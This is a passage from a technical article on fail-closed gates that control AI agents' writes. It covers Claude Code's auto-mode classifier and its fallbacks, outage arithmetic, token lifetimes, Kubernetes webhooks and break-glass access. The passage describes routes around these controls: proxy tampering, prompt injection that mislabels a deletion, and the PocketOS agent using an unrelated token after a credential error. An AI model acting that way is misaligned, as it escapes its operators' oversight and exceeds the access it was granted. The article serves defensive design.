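The data may have changed by the time somebody approves a draft. OpenPort therefore has an optional version check, called a *state witness*. The gateway stores a hash of the data's version or state with the draft, and refuses the write if the hash no longer matches.

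An agent that receives no reply can also create duplicate drafts. It might submit the same refund five times, and a reviewer might approve two of the drafts. OpenPort prevents the second payment if the agent attaches the same identifier to every attempt, because the gateway must treat those attempts as one execution. If the agent generates a new identifier each time, the reviewer has to spot the duplicates.

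Drafts do not help with urgent work, or when the gateway's database is down, because creating a draft requires writing to that database. The agent also has to treat a draft as unfinished. If it tells the customer that the refund is on its way and the draft is later rejected, that statement will be false.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, a product already in use, distinguishes several of these outcomes. In its *auto mode*, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. By default it blocks actions such as production deployments and mass deletions in cloud storage. Auto mode relies on a model's judgement instead of a signed token, and it lets most file edits in the working directory through without review. The classifier's accuracy is a separate issue from what happens when it does not answer.

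Claude Code can ask the server that runs the model to review actions as part of the session's normal requests. According to Anthropic's documentation on permission modes, its response to a missing review depends on what is missing:

- **No verdict for an action:** Claude Code denies the action. This happens if the check times out, the response ends before the verdict arrives, or the verdict is unreadable.
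- **No review of the session:** Claude Code sends its own requests to a classifier. This happens if the server does not offer reviews for that session, or if a proxy (a server that relays the traffic) removes the request for a review or its results.

The fallback fails closed. A classifier still has to approve each action that needs review, and if that classifier is unavailable or its reply is unreadable, the action does not run. However, whoever controls the proxy can influence which classifier reviews the session, because removing the results triggers the fallback, while cutting a response short triggers a denial. That would matter if the fallback classifier were easier to fool.

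Claude Code can also deny an action if a *hook* (a script that runs automatically) changes the action after the server has reviewed it. The verdict applies to the earlier version, so Claude has to submit the action again.

If a conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier request, Claude Code asks the user to decide in an interactive session and does not run the action in a session without a user. When a *subagent* (an agent that handles part of a larger task) finishes its work, the classifier reviews its report. If the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code delivers the report anyway, with a note to verify the work. This step fails open, but the report is only text, and the subagent's actions already went through the usual checks.

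Claude Code treats repeated refusals differently from repeated failures to get a verdict. After the classifier blocks 3 actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, which a person can supply. If a run has no way to ask a user, the blocked action does not go ahead, but Claude keeps working.

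When the server gives no verdict, the denial message indicates whether one retry could help, and Claude Code sometimes waits before letting Claude try again. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code stops Claude's turn, or ends the run with an error if no user is present. Some denials, such as those caused by a hook, do not count towards the ten.

Before version 2.1.225, Claude Code treated some missing answers as refusals. A separate safety filter sometimes rejects the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. When this happened, Claude received the same message as for a real refusal, and the denial counted towards the limits on refusals. Claude now receives a different message, which states that nobody has judged the action unsafe and instructs Claude to continue with other tasks because a retry would trigger the filter again.

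Before version 2.1.216 of Claude Code, an expired sign-in token made every classifier request fail, so auto mode denied every action it needed to check until the token was refreshed. Claude Code now renews the token and retries once. The same remedy applies to an expired authorization token.

### Should writes stop when the audit log is down?

An audit log records who changed what and when. If the log fails, the gate may still be able to confirm that a write has permission, so the argument for blocking the write is weaker than when the issuer is down.

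NIST's catalogue of security controls covers this failure in AU-5, "Response to Audit Logging Process Failures". In the text reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, an organization must alert specified people within a set time and take any additional actions it has chosen, such as shutting down the system, overwriting the oldest records, or stopping record generation. According to the control's discussion, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, the organization may also decide to do nothing beyond sending the alert.

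Cloudaware's *AU-5(4) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures* quotes a stricter optional version that requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced level of service, unless the organization has another way to keep the log. A company that adopts it could stop its agents' writes and keep reads available.

If writes continue when logging fails, an empty log no longer shows that nothing happened. An attacker could fill the log's disk and then make changes that investigators cannot trace. Zabolotnii treats a missing record as a system failure rather than paperwork to complete later. But disks also fill up for innocent reasons, and a gate that stops writes whenever the log fails lets an attacker easily halt the business. Overwriting the oldest records keeps both the writes and the log going, but an agent could then erase the record of a harmful write by making thousands of harmless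 ones.

A practical compromise is to require a local record before each write and copy that record to the central log later, so the gate can keep working if the central log goes down. ZeroGate already stores its receipt in the same transaction as the used nonce, so it does not release a write it cannot record locally.

Local records take up little space. At one write per second and one kilobyte per record, 10 gigabytes would hold almost four months of records. The main weakness is that someone who takes over the machine could alter the records before they reach the central log. If the local storage fails as well, the gate should at least block permanent deletions, because they might leave neither the data nor any record of who deleted it.

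## How much availability and speed does a fail-closed gate cost?

When a gate fails closed, an outage in the governance layer also stops the agents' writes. The gate delays the writes it allows, usually by a few hundredths of a second unless a person has to approve them. It also refuses some legitimate writes, which can do more harm than the outages or the delay.

### Adding up the downtime

*Availability* is the share of time that a service works. A store that is available 99.95% of the time is down for 0.05% of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 4.4 hours. If a write needs several services and they fail independently, the chance that all of them are working is the product of their availabilities:

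*A* = *A*₁ × *A*₂ × … × *A*ₙ

| What a write needs | Availability | Hours without writes per year |
|---|---|---|
| The store alone (99.95%) | 99.95% | 4.4 |
| The store and a gate at 99.9% | 99.85% | 13.1 |
| The store and three services at 99.9% each | 99.65% | 30.6 |

The three services in the last row might be a gate, a policy service and an approval service. The product should include only services that must respond during the write. The gate does not affect reads that bypass it.

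If the gate in the second row failed open, writes would be unavailable for only 4.4 hours a year, but an agent making one write per second could make more than 30,000 unchecked writes during the roughly 8.8 hours the gate was down. As in the earlier decision rule, whether preventing those writes is worth the extra downtime depends on how harmful a bad write and a delay would be.

Outages of different lengths can add up to the same yearly total. A gate that is down for 8.8 hours a year might be down for a minute and a half every day, which most agents could wait out, or be down once for a whole working day.

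The calculation assumes that the store and the gate fail independently, but the result changes little if they do not. If they never fail at the same time, writes are unavailable for 13.1 hours. If the gate is also down during every store failure, the total is 8.8 hours. A shared cause of failure therefore reduces the downtime a gate adds. If an agent's model, database and gate all run in the same cloud, the gate may add no downtime when that cloud goes down, because the agent could not have worked anyway.

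### What a second copy gains

Shared causes of failure distort a calculation about backup copies much more. Suppose a company runs two copies of its gate, each available 99.9% of the time, and either can handle every request. If they fail independently, the chance that both are down is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. That amounts to 32 seconds of downtime a year, compared with 8.8 hours for a single copy.

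Two copies often run the same code and read the same policy records, however. Suppose a tenth of each copy's downtime comes from causes that take down both. The chance that neither works is then approximately

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

This is about 53 minutes of downtime a year, 100 times the earlier estimate. A third copy would cut that by only about 25 seconds, because the shared causes would take it down too. The one-tenth share is an example. Few operators could measure their own share, because failures that take down every copy are rare.

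A power failure in Google's UK region on 20 October 2026 is a physical example. Google Cloud (2026) reported that the data centre had an active and a standby controller for starting its emergency generators. One of the data centre's two power feeds was disconnected for repairs when the other failed. Both controllers ran the same logic and used the same sensors, which still detected voltage on the disconnected feed. Neither controller started the generators, and the batteries ran out. The main disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes.

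### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

A larger outage began in Service Control, a Google Cloud program that does a job similar to a gate's. When a program sends a request to a Google Cloud API, Google checks whether the request is authorized and within limits such as quotas. Service Control is central to these checks. It runs separately in each region and reads policies from a database there. Ventrata, a customer whose checkout and payments the outage disrupted, posted Google's full report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The passages on the cause that Willison (2025) quoted match Ventrata's copy.

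On 29 May, Google added code to Service Control for extra quota checks. It released the code one region at a time, a standard way to limit the damage from a faulty release. But the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the release. The code could not handle missing data, and Google had not put it behind a feature flag, which would have let engineers turn it on gradually. According to the report, a flag would have exposed the fault in testing.

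At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. Google copies quota policies worldwide almost instantly, so the change reached every region within seconds. Service Control tried to use a value that was not there, crashed, restarted, and crashed again on the same record. The regional copies of Service Control gave no protection because they all ran the same code on the same data.

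Google's engineers began investigating within 2 minutes and found the cause within 10. The new code had an off switch, which they finished applying everywhere about 40 minutes after the outage started. Smaller regions then began to recover. In us-central1, one of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. Service Control lacked *randomized exponential backoff*, in which each program waits a random and increasingly long time between attempts so that they do not all retry at once. Engineers had to limit the restarts and send some traffic to other databases, and full recovery in us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

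Google (2025) reported in an earlier summary that the incident lasted three hours and that most regions recovered within two. Three hours is about a third of the downtime that 99.9% availability allows in a year. The summary lists more than 70 affected Google Cloud products, including the service that manages access permissions and the API for Google's Gemini models. Virtual machines and data streams that were already running continued to work. Some effects outlasted the incident. Ventrata declared its services fully recovered almost an hour after Google's official end time, and ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that knock-on effects ended after 6 p.m. Pacific time, about seven hours after the start.

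Google's first public notice came about an hour into the outage because its status page had gone down too. Some customers who ran their monitoring on Google Cloud received no alert. An operator whose alerts depend on the same services as the gate could also receive no alert when those services fail.

Service Control blocked requests because of a bug, so the outage is weak evidence about whether failing closed is a good policy. But it shows that a policy record can be as dangerous as new code. Google promised to roll out such data gradually in future, with time to catch errors, even where the business wants it everywhere at once. For a gate on AI writes, gradual rollout conflicts with fast revocation. If a policy change takes an hour to reach every gate, an agent can keep using a withdrawn permission for up to an hour at gates that have not received the change.

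### Which checks did Google promise to fail open?

After the outage, Google promised to divide Service Control into parts "so the functionality is isolated and fails open". Service Control could then still serve API requests if one check failed. The report does not list the checks this covers, so it is unclear whether the change applies only to quota checks, like the faulty one, or also to authorization checks, which are part of the same wider system.

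Quotas are a special case in Google's documentation for outside developers. *Method*, Google Cloud's page on the request that checks and uses quota, says that callers "must fail-open" when the server returns certain errors. Google may send such errors on purpose to make sure that no program depends on the quota check. For Service Control in general, Google Cloud lets developers choose whether a server that cannot reach it ignores the error or refuses the request with HTTP status 503, "service unavailable".

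Google probably meant quota checks and the like. Nothing in the report suggests that Google would accept a request to delete a customer's database without checking who sent it. But the documentation covers developers who build on Service Control, not Google's own systems, so it cannot confirm which checks Google meant.

On this reading, the promise does not justify letting an agent's writes through without authorization. It suits low-stakes limits such as the file quota discussed earlier, but some AI quotas protect much more. If an agent's quota limits payments, a check that fails open could let the agent spend money the company cannot recover.

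Isolation, the other half of the promise, applies whether a gate fails open or closed. If a gate counts storage use and verifies authorization tokens in one program, a bug in the counting can disable both checks. If the checks run separately, the gate can skip the broken count and still refuse unauthorized writes.

Cloudflare Access controls who can log in to a customer's internal applications, and Cloudflare deliberately designed its login check to fail closed. Access kept its policies and user identities in Workers KV, a Cloudflare data store that ran partly on an outside cloud provider. When that provider had an outage on June 12, 2025, Cloudflare's services were disrupted for 2 hours and 28 minutes (Hartman and Desai, 2025, *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*). Every login that depended on a user's identity failed, according to the part of Cloudflare's account that Code and Chaos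 reproduces. Some remote sessions that were already open also failed to save their command logs.

Cloudflare later rebuilt Workers KV to make it more available, as Robinson and Trautmann explain in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance*. Making a check's dependencies more reliable reduces downtime without letting anyone in unchecked.

### How many milliseconds does the check take?

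Two of the 2026 designs have detailed timings, both from the designers' own tests. Neither set of tests included a version without a gate, so the timings don't show the full delay that a gate adds.

Santos-Grueiro timed CommitGate, the software that applies the CTA rule, against a program that received the same evidence and applied the same policy but didn't use CommitGate's structured certificates. Both programs checked the evidence, obtained a reservation from the approval service, and then used the reservation to make the write. The tests ran on a desktop computer, on one cloud machine, and on two cloud machines in the same data centre zone.

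Santos-Grueiro compared CommitGate with a simpler program and found that CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the median time of the first step, admission. The complete path took 47 to 57 milliseconds with CommitGate, on average less than a millisecond longer than with the simpler program. Putting the approval service and the data on separate machines added 2.4 to 3.0 milliseconds, so in these tests the network added more delay than CommitGate's extra checks.

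Differences this small are hard to measure. On one cloud machine, the final step took 0.15 to 0.19 milliseconds longer in the CommitGate runs, even though both programs ran the same code for that step. In a single desktop run that always tested the simpler program first, CommitGate's full path was 11 milliseconds slower. The later figures are more reliable because Santos-Grueiro repeated those tests six times and alternated the order.

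The desktop run also gives a rough idea of how much time the gate adds. With the simpler program, issuing the reservation took about 26 milliseconds and using it to make the write took about 29. Admission took about 5 milliseconds in the later runs. Without a gate, there would be no admission or reservation step, which suggests that authorization accounted for about half the total time. Checking more evidence adds little. A certificate with 3 pieces of evidence took about 0.015 milliseconds to check, and one with 66 took about 0.27.

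Wang timed ZeroGate on 4,800 real writes to Azure, all of which succeeded. The test compared two ways of scheduling the same work, using 1, 8 or 32 worker processes. In the first, a worker picked up a write and then asked the issuer for a token. In the second, the issuer approved a batch of 160 writes before any worker started on them.

| Workers | Final check, approval on demand | Final check, approval in advance | Whole process, approval on demand | Whole process, approval in advance |
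|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 ms | 11 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45 ms | 10 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334 ms | 10 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

The columns for the final check give the 95th-percentile time, so at least 95% of writes took no longer than this. This time runs from when a worker picked up the write to when the gate gave permission, so it excludes the upload. The columns for the whole process give the average time from the start of approval until the service confirmed the stored data.

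Approving writes in advance made the final check up to 97% faster but the whole process slower at every level. Each write still had to be approved, and it then waited while the issuer approved the rest of its batch, and again until a worker was free. One write that Wang describes spent nearly 1,162 of its 1,295 milliseconds waiting. Approval took 7 milliseconds, the final check 7, the upload 103 and the confirmation 16.

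Waiting for approval adds no delay if the write has to wait anyway. If a company finishes a report on Monday for publication on Tuesday, the issuer can approve the upload overnight. An agent that decides what to write from the result of its previous step can't ask for approval that early. Wang's figures also leave out approvals that an agent never uses, which would waste the issuer's time.

Checks with 32 workers were slow partly because of how the test sent its requests. With approval on demand, all the workers competed for the issuer while uploading data. Approving a batch first spread that load differently, so the 324-millisecond gap does not isolate the effect of getting approval early.

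Delays like these matter little for most agents, because a language model often takes seconds to produce each request. A task with 100 sequential writes would spend under 6 seconds on CommitGate's complete path, including the writes themselves. The delay would matter much more for a program that makes thousands of writes a minute.

### Waiting for a person

Software issued every approval in both sets of timings. When a person has to approve a write, the machine's share of the delay becomes negligible.

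Suppose a reviewer takes ten minutes to answer, more than 10,000 times as long as CommitGate's complete path. Even if only 1 write in 100 needs a reviewer, review adds an average of 6 seconds per write, about 100 times the machine delay. An operator who wants faster agents would therefore gain more by sending fewer writes to reviewers than by speeding up the gate.

Reviewers are also available far less than software. One who works 40 hours a week is available 24% of the time, and a request that arrives just after 5 p.m. on Friday may wait 64 hours until Monday morning. The product formula works poorly here because the requests are not lost and the absences are predictable. But if the data changes during a long wait, an approval tied to the old version is useless.

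### Writes refused by mistake

A gate that is working can also refuse writes it should allow. If it wrongly refuses a share *f* of legitimate writes, the share that gets through is

*A*(store) × *A*(gate) × (1 − *f*)

With the store at 99.95%, the gate at 99.9% and *f* at 1%, about 1.15% of legitimate writes fail. That is equivalent to 101 hours of outage a year, compared with 13.1 hours if the gate never rejected a legitimate write by mistake. Even if an operator spent heavily on backup copies and retried the failed writes, a badly written policy would still block most of them.

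The published tests provide little evidence about the size of *f*. ZeroGate's decision code refused none of the 100 legitimate test requests, from which Wang calculates a 95% interval of zero to 3.7%. At the upper end, the gate would block as many legitimate writes as 324 hours of downtime a year. The 100 requests were variations on five scenarios that Wang wrote, so the interval is narrower than the evidence justifies.

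Santos-Grueiro's protected sink refused no writes in the service tasks where nothing changed while the agent worked. Most of the mistaken refusals described earlier came from approvals tied to facts irrelevant to the write.

Slow software can also cause refusals. In one desktop test, 16 workers shared a single client program but updated different records, so they did not compete for the same data. The program typically took 342 milliseconds between receiving a reservation and using it, and almost every write failed when reservations lasted only 100 milliseconds. On cloud machines with a separate client program for each worker, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds, and 95.5% to 96.8% of writes succeeded with 100-millisecond reservations. With 300-millisecond reservations, at least 99.69% succeeded in every repetition.

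Across all the desktop stress tests, 11,524 of 34,400 attempted writes succeeded. Of the rest, 15,090 failed because their reservations expired and 7,786 because another write had already changed the record. The tests deliberately used very short limits and heavy competition, so ordinary agents should lose far fewer writes. Longer reservations would have saved many of the writes that failed through expiry, but slowed revocation.

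## How can operators keep work going without failing open?

During an outage, a gate can accept a write without failing open if somebody permitted that write beforehand and the gate can still verify the permission. Operators can prepare by keeping a copy of the policy at the gate, issuing tokens in advance, running several gates, or preapproving low-risk kinds of write. These measures let some work continue, but they also make the gate rely on older information or create new ways for things to go wrong. A person may need emergency access in situations nobody prepared for.

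### Keeping a copy of the policy at the gate

A gate with its own signed copy of the rules can approve or reject a write without a network call. Wang notes that existing policy engines such as Open Policy Agent and Cedar can run this way if the facts they need are also available locally. The agent can then propose new writes during an outage, even ones nobody foresaw, as long as the rules cover them.

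A gate that relies on a signed copy of the rules may apply old ones. Suppose it loses contact with the governance layer at 11:55, and at noon the company forbids agents to issue refunds. The gate will keep allowing refunds. The signature proves that nobody altered the rules, but not that they are current.

Wang notes that a gate that has lost contact with the governance layer cannot tell whether nothing has changed or someone has withdrawn a permission. The gate can keep using rules that may be out of date, refuse writes until it reconnects, or rely on a *lease*, which here means the governance layer's guarantee that it will not change certain facts before a set time. With a five-minute lease, the gate can safely use its copy for five minutes, but anyone who wants to change a rule must either reach every gate or wait for the leases to run out. An expiry time on the copy limits how old the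 rules can get, but it does not guarantee that they will stay unchanged until then.

Microsoft's Entra ID, a sign-in service for companies formerly called Azure AD, has a backup service that issues new access tokens when the main service is down. If the backup cannot check a condition such as group membership, it treats the condition as unchanged since the user's last access before the outage, according to Microsoft. The user must have signed in within the previous three days, with the same app on the same device, and must not have had a credential change or other revocation since (Microsoft's *backup authentication system*). New sessions get no access (Microsoft's *Conditional Access*).

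People who were already working can therefore continue, but new arrivals have to wait. Administrators also cannot change group membership during the outage, according to Virtualization Review's *resilient identity foundation* (2026), so an employee who should leave a group that day may keep its access until the service recovers. Most companies would probably accept that for reading email, but relying on an assumption up to three days old would be much more dangerous for an agent that can delete a database.

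### How long should a token last?

A token that the issuer signed before an outage remains usable until it expires, because the gate can verify the signature without contacting the issuer. Suppose an agent receives a token at noon, just before the issuer goes down until 12:10. If the owner withdraws approval at 12:02, the withdrawal cannot reach the gate until the issuer is back.

| | 30-second token | 30-minute token |
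|---|---|---|
| Gate accepts it until | 12:00:30 | 12:30 |
| Time covered during the outage | 30 seconds | All 10 minutes |
| Usable after approval is withdrawn | No | For 28 minutes |

If the gate receives a list of withdrawn approvals as soon as the issuer recovers, it can reject the longer token from 12:10 onward, which cuts the 28 minutes to 8. As with reservations, clock differences can extend each of these times by up to 2*ε*.

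A token with a 30-minute lifetime can still expire during a 10-minute outage. If agents renew their tokens for standing permissions only when they expire, the tokens in use when an outage starts at noon have anywhere from zero to 30 minutes left, and about a third will expire before 12:10. Renewing each token when it has 10 minutes left avoids this.

SPIRE, a program that issues identity certificates to software, can renew them early so that they stay valid through downtime. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, an operator sets a target of at least 24 hours for how much downtime the certificates should survive, and SPIRE renews each certificate when its remaining lifetime falls to that target. The full lifetime must be at least 12 hours longer than the target, so a 24-hour target requires certificates that last at least 36 hours. These certificates prove which program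 is making a request, not that anyone approved a particular write. A gate could accept a long-lived identity certificate and still require a short-lived authorization token.

The lifetime should also allow for the time it takes to reconnect. By default, SPIRE waits 5 seconds after a failed attempt to contact its server, then makes each wait 50% longer, up to 4 minutes. If a 10-minute outage starts at noon and the first attempt fails then, the last retry during the outage comes at about 12:09:30 and the next at about 12:13, so the machine goes more than 13 minutes without reaching the server. Operators can set a lower maximum wait, but then more machines will contact the server while it is still recovering.

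Clock errors are more serious when tokens have very short lifetimes. If a gate's clock is a minute fast, it will refuse every 30-second token as expired, even when the issuer is working. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026), a guide to running SPIRE with one-hour certificates, tells operators to set the clocks correctly first.

The issuer can sign exact, single-use tokens in advance only for writes that are already fixed. An agent that uploads one finished file per second would need 600 tokens to cover a 10-minute outage. Wang suggests limiting how far ahead the issuer approves writes and how many unused tokens can exist at once. Wang also suggests cancelling tokens when relevant facts change, but during an outage the cancellation may not reach the gate.

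### Running more than one gate

A second gate in another region can take over when the first fails, but the two must share a record of used nonces. Suppose an agent has a token for a $500 payment, and somebody copies it. The gate in London accepts the token and marks its nonce as used. If the gate in Frankfurt keeps a separate record, the nonce is still unused there, so that gate accepts the copy. The company pays $1,000 even though both gates checked the token correctly. Wang notes that copying the gate's database to each region does not prevent this, because the copies stop matching as soon as one gate accepts a token.

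Restoring a gate from a backup can cause the same problem. A backup from midnight contains no record of tokens used since then, so the restored gate should refuse every token issued before it restarted. Agents lose very little prepared work if tokens last 30 seconds, but they may have to request hundreds of tokens again if tokens last a day.

Both regions can use one shared record, but a region that cannot reach it has to refuse writes. Operators can instead assign each token to one region, so that only the London gate can accept a token marked "London". That gate then needs no connection to Frankfurt. If London fails, its tokens are useless until someone reassigns them. Before that happens, the operator must make sure the London gate cannot come back and accept them too. Wang describes both approaches but has not built either.

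Operators can also run a second issuer. The SPIFFE guide describes running two identity servers so that losing one makes no difference, but warns that this depends on keeping them physically separate.

### Sorting writes by risk

Agents can often continue useful work while the gate refuses only their most dangerous writes. A company might use classes like these:

| Class | Example | During an outage |
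|---|---|---|
| Reads | Looking up a ticket | Continue under existing read permissions |
| Sandbox work | Testing code in a disposable copy | Continue |
| Reversible changes | Editing a ticket when the system keeps the old text | Continue up to a limit |
| Irreversible writes | Sending a payment, or deleting data that has no backup | Stop, or save as drafts for later review |

Before an outage, the policy owner signs a rule for each permitted class of write, and the gate checks every write against those rules. The gate stops any write that fits no permitted class. This applies the idea behind *AuthGuard-R*'s list of approved emergency actions to routine work.

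Entra ID lets administrators make this choice for each policy. If they turn off the backup service's assumptions for a policy, Entra blocks sign-ins covered by that policy during an outage, according to Microsoft's *resilience defaults*. A company could block sign-ins to its payroll system and still let staff read their email.

The policy and data owners have to set the classes. Wang has the policy owner decide how the system should behave when something fails, and the destination system's owner define when a retry is safe. The data's owner is also most likely to know whether deleted records can be restored.

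The agent must not choose the class, because that would let it approve its own writes. Instructions on a malicious web page could lead it to label the deletion of a production database as "temporary cleanup" and submit it during an outage. Santos-Grueiro's rule that an agent cannot create its own evidence should apply here, so the gate should work out the class from the final request.

Even then, classification is difficult. Wang proposes sorting actions by what they do rather than by the name of the tool or their place in a task, but has not tested a system that does this. A request that looks like a read may disclose private data or trigger a change in another service. Permission to deploy a program does not include permission to announce the deployment to customers. If an action's effect is unclear, Wang would have the system ask for clarification or refuse.

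Whether a change is reversible can depend on what happens next. A change to a Git branch is easy to undo unless another program automatically deploys it to customers. The number of changes matters too, so the reversible class needs a limit. If undoing an edit takes one minute, undoing 100 bad edits takes less than two hours, but undoing 10,000 takes nearly 167 hours.

### Kubernetes admission webhooks

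Kubernetes has a widely used gate, the *admission webhook*, that operators can set to fail open or closed. It can check AI agents' writes along with everyone else's, though it was not designed for agents. When Kubernetes receives a request to create, change or delete an object, its central API server can send the request to the webhook, a separate program that inspects it. A *mutating* webhook can alter the request, for example by adding a missing label. A *validating* webhook then allows or refuses the result.

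If the webhook returns an error or does not reply in time, the API server follows a setting called the *failure policy*. The server rejects the request under "Fail", the default, and continues without the webhook under "Ignore". The timeout is 10 seconds by default and can be set from 1 to 30 seconds, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*.

A long timeout can stop writes even when the policy is "Ignore". The API server calls mutating webhooks one after another, so three that do not respond can delay a write by 30 seconds at the default setting. The most common Kubernetes client library also times out after 30 seconds, according to older documentation from the hosting company SysEleven (SysEleven's *custom webhooks*). The client may therefore cancel the request before the API server lets it through. With a 2-second timeout, the three webhooks would add only 6 seconds. But if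 the timeout is too short, a webhook that is merely slow will also count as failed.

"Fail" can cause a deadlock if the webhook checks the writes that Kubernetes needs to restart it. Kubernetes runs programs in units called *Pods*, and starting a replacement Pod requires a write:

1. The machine running the only copy of the webhook fails.
2. Kubernetes tries to create a replacement Pod on another machine.
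3. The API server sends that request to the webhook and gets no reply, so it rejects the request.
4. The replacement cannot start, so the webhook stays down.

iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training exercise based on an outage at the company Jetstack, describes a similar sequence and notes that each step is reasonable on its own. As an emergency fix, it suggests switching the policy to "Ignore" or deleting the webhook's configuration. Either would end the deadlock, but every write that the webhook used to check would then go through unchecked until someone restored the setting. A narrower fix is to exempt the part of the cluster that runs the webhook, so that the replacement can start while the gate continues to protect everything else.

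It is better to make that exemption before an outage. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends excluding the webhook's own *namespace*, a named section of the cluster, along with the namespace for Kubernetes' own components. Two webhooks should not check each other's Pods, because neither could restart if both failed. A webhook also should not check the network or storage software it needs to run. The guidance also recommends short timeouts and several copies of the webhook behind a load balancer, which sends requests to copies that are working.

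For simpler rules, Kubernetes recommends its built-in policies over webhooks. The API server evaluates these policies itself, so there is no separate webhook to fail. Kubernetes also advises letting mutating webhooks fail open and using a validating check on the final request. If a webhook that adds a missing label is down, requests that already have the label can proceed, while the validating check rejects the rest. This is safe only if the validating check covers everything that matters and does not itself fail open.

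An exempt namespace also creates a way around the gate, because an agent that can write there could replace the webhook with a program that approves everything. Kubernetes therefore advises restricting who can change that namespace or edit the webhook's configuration. The exemption can also fail unnoticed. SysEleven warns that the filter matches a namespace's labels, not its name, so an operator who enters the name where a label belongs may have excluded nothing.

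### Break-glass access

Break-glass access lets a named person make an urgent change while the gate is refusing writes. Wang accepts this as legitimate if it has its own authentication, a defined scope and a record of each use. An automatic fallback hidden in the retry code does not qualify, because it would let the agent bypass the gate by failing often enough.

A few on-call staff should hold this access, and agents should not. If an engineer pastes an emergency credential into an agent's session, the agent can use it for anything the credential allows, as the PocketOS agent did with the token it found. The engineer can still read a command the agent proposes and run it personally.

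Emergency access must also work when the usual sign-in service is down. Entra's backup service would not admit someone starting a new session, so it would not help with an emergency account that nobody has used for months. A company could instead keep a hardware key in a safe that takes two people to open. This makes misuse harder but delays the response if one of them is asleep.

The permission should cover the immediate problem and then expire. For example, an engineer restarting a failed approval service might get one hour of access to that service and no access to customer data. The log should record the person, the reason and every command. It should be stored where the engineer cannot edit it, on a system that does not depend on the failed services. Someone else should review the log afterwards.

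An example in Kubernetes' documentation uses a "breakglass" condition to make the API server skip a webhook for users who hold a special permission. The API server checks this permission itself, so the bypass works when the webhook is down. The webhook in the example controls changes to permissions, so if it fails, only someone who already has break-glass access can grant it to anyone else. At least one person must therefore hold it beforehand.

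The example has no time limit, and its condition applies on ordinary days as well as during outages. A Kubernetes role that allows every action on every resource would automatically include the special permission, so an agent with that role would always skip the gate, even though nobody meant to give it emergency access.

Emergency (break-glass) access becomes a way of failing open if staff use it often. If they use it for an hour three times a week, the bypass is open for 156 hours a year, about 18 times the annual downtime of a gate with 99.9% availability. Staff may start using it whenever the gate is slow or refuses something they want. If the same reason keeps appearing in the log, the operator should fix the policy or approve that kind of write in advance.

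### Changing the policy in stages

Before enforcing a new policy, operators can run it in *shadow mode*, in which the gate only records what it would have refused. This can reveal requests that the gate would wrongly refuse and types of request that it cannot interpret. Wang points out that shadow mode cannot show that the gate would stop a bad write, because the gate blocks nothing in this mode.

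For a new mutating webhook, Kubernetes recommends starting with the failure policy set to "Ignore" in a single test namespace, then extending the webhook to others while watching for problems. An operator who uses the same approach for a validating webhook must remember to change the setting to "Fail" at the end. Otherwise the gate will seem to work until its first outage, when it will let every write through.

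Permission revocations should not wait for a staged rollout. The operator can send them through a separate channel that carries only the identifiers of revoked permissions, in a fixed, simple format that is easier to check for errors than a new set of rules. Entra's continuous access evaluation, for example, ends sessions in near real time instead of waiting up to an hour for a token to expire, according to Virtualization Review.

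### Alerts on refusals

Alerts can catch problems that testing missed. Suppose a gate normally refuses 10 of every 1,000 writes, and after a policy change it refuses 60. The operator should pause the rollout and look at the extra 50. A mistake in the new policy is the more likely cause, but they may be attacks. A sudden fall to zero refusals also needs investigation, because agents may have found a way around the gate.

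The alert should count refusals and missing verdicts separately, since they need different repairs. Kubernetes labels each rejection in its counter to show whether the webhook refused the request or failed to answer. The counter covers only rejections, so it omits requests that "Ignore" lets through after a webhook failure. An operator who uses "Ignore" needs another alert for those cases.

### Practising an outage

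Published tests have large gaps. Santos-Grueiro says the CommitGate experiments did not cover conditions such as issuer outages, denial-of-service attacks and recovery across several machines. Wang proposes outage tests for buyers but does not report running them on a deployed product. Operators therefore have to test how their own systems behave, starting with a copy that contains no customer data.

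| Drill | What it should show |
|---|---|
| Stop the issuer | Irreversible writes stop within the agreed time, while prepared and low-risk work continues |
| Stop every gate, then attempt a write with the agent's own credentials | The write does not reach the sink |
| Cut off one gate, then withdraw a permission | The gate stops accepting the permission by the promised deadline |
| Present the same token in two regions at once | Only one region accepts it |
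| Set a gate's clock wrong | An alert identifies the clock as the cause, and the gate does not accept expired tokens |
| Shut down the whole governance layer and restart it | It starts without needing its own approval, and without the rush of restarts that slowed Google's recovery |
| Turn off the usual sign-in service and use break-glass access | The right person can get in, the access expires on time, and the log is complete |

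The operator should compare the data at the sink before and after each drill, because a write that bypassed the gate would not appear in the gate's records. Wang recommends agreeing on the limits and naming the person responsible for recovery before the test begins. If any write remains unexplained afterwards, Wang would halt the rollout until someone finds the cause.

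## What do AI agents do when a write is refused?

When a gate refuses a write, an AI agent reads the refusal as text and chooses what to do next, whereas an ordinary program does what its programmer decided in advance. A backup script, for example, might log a "permission denied" error and exit. An agent may retry the write, ask for permission, stop and report the problem, or switch to something it is allowed to do. It may also look for another way to make the same change, as the PocketOS agent did when it got a credential error and used a token from an unrelated file.

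If every route to durable state passes through the gate, nothing the agent chooses to do after a refusal lets an unauthorized write commit. But its choice determines whether it finishes the task by permitted means and whether it tells the user truthfully what happened.

### Does it help to tell the agent?

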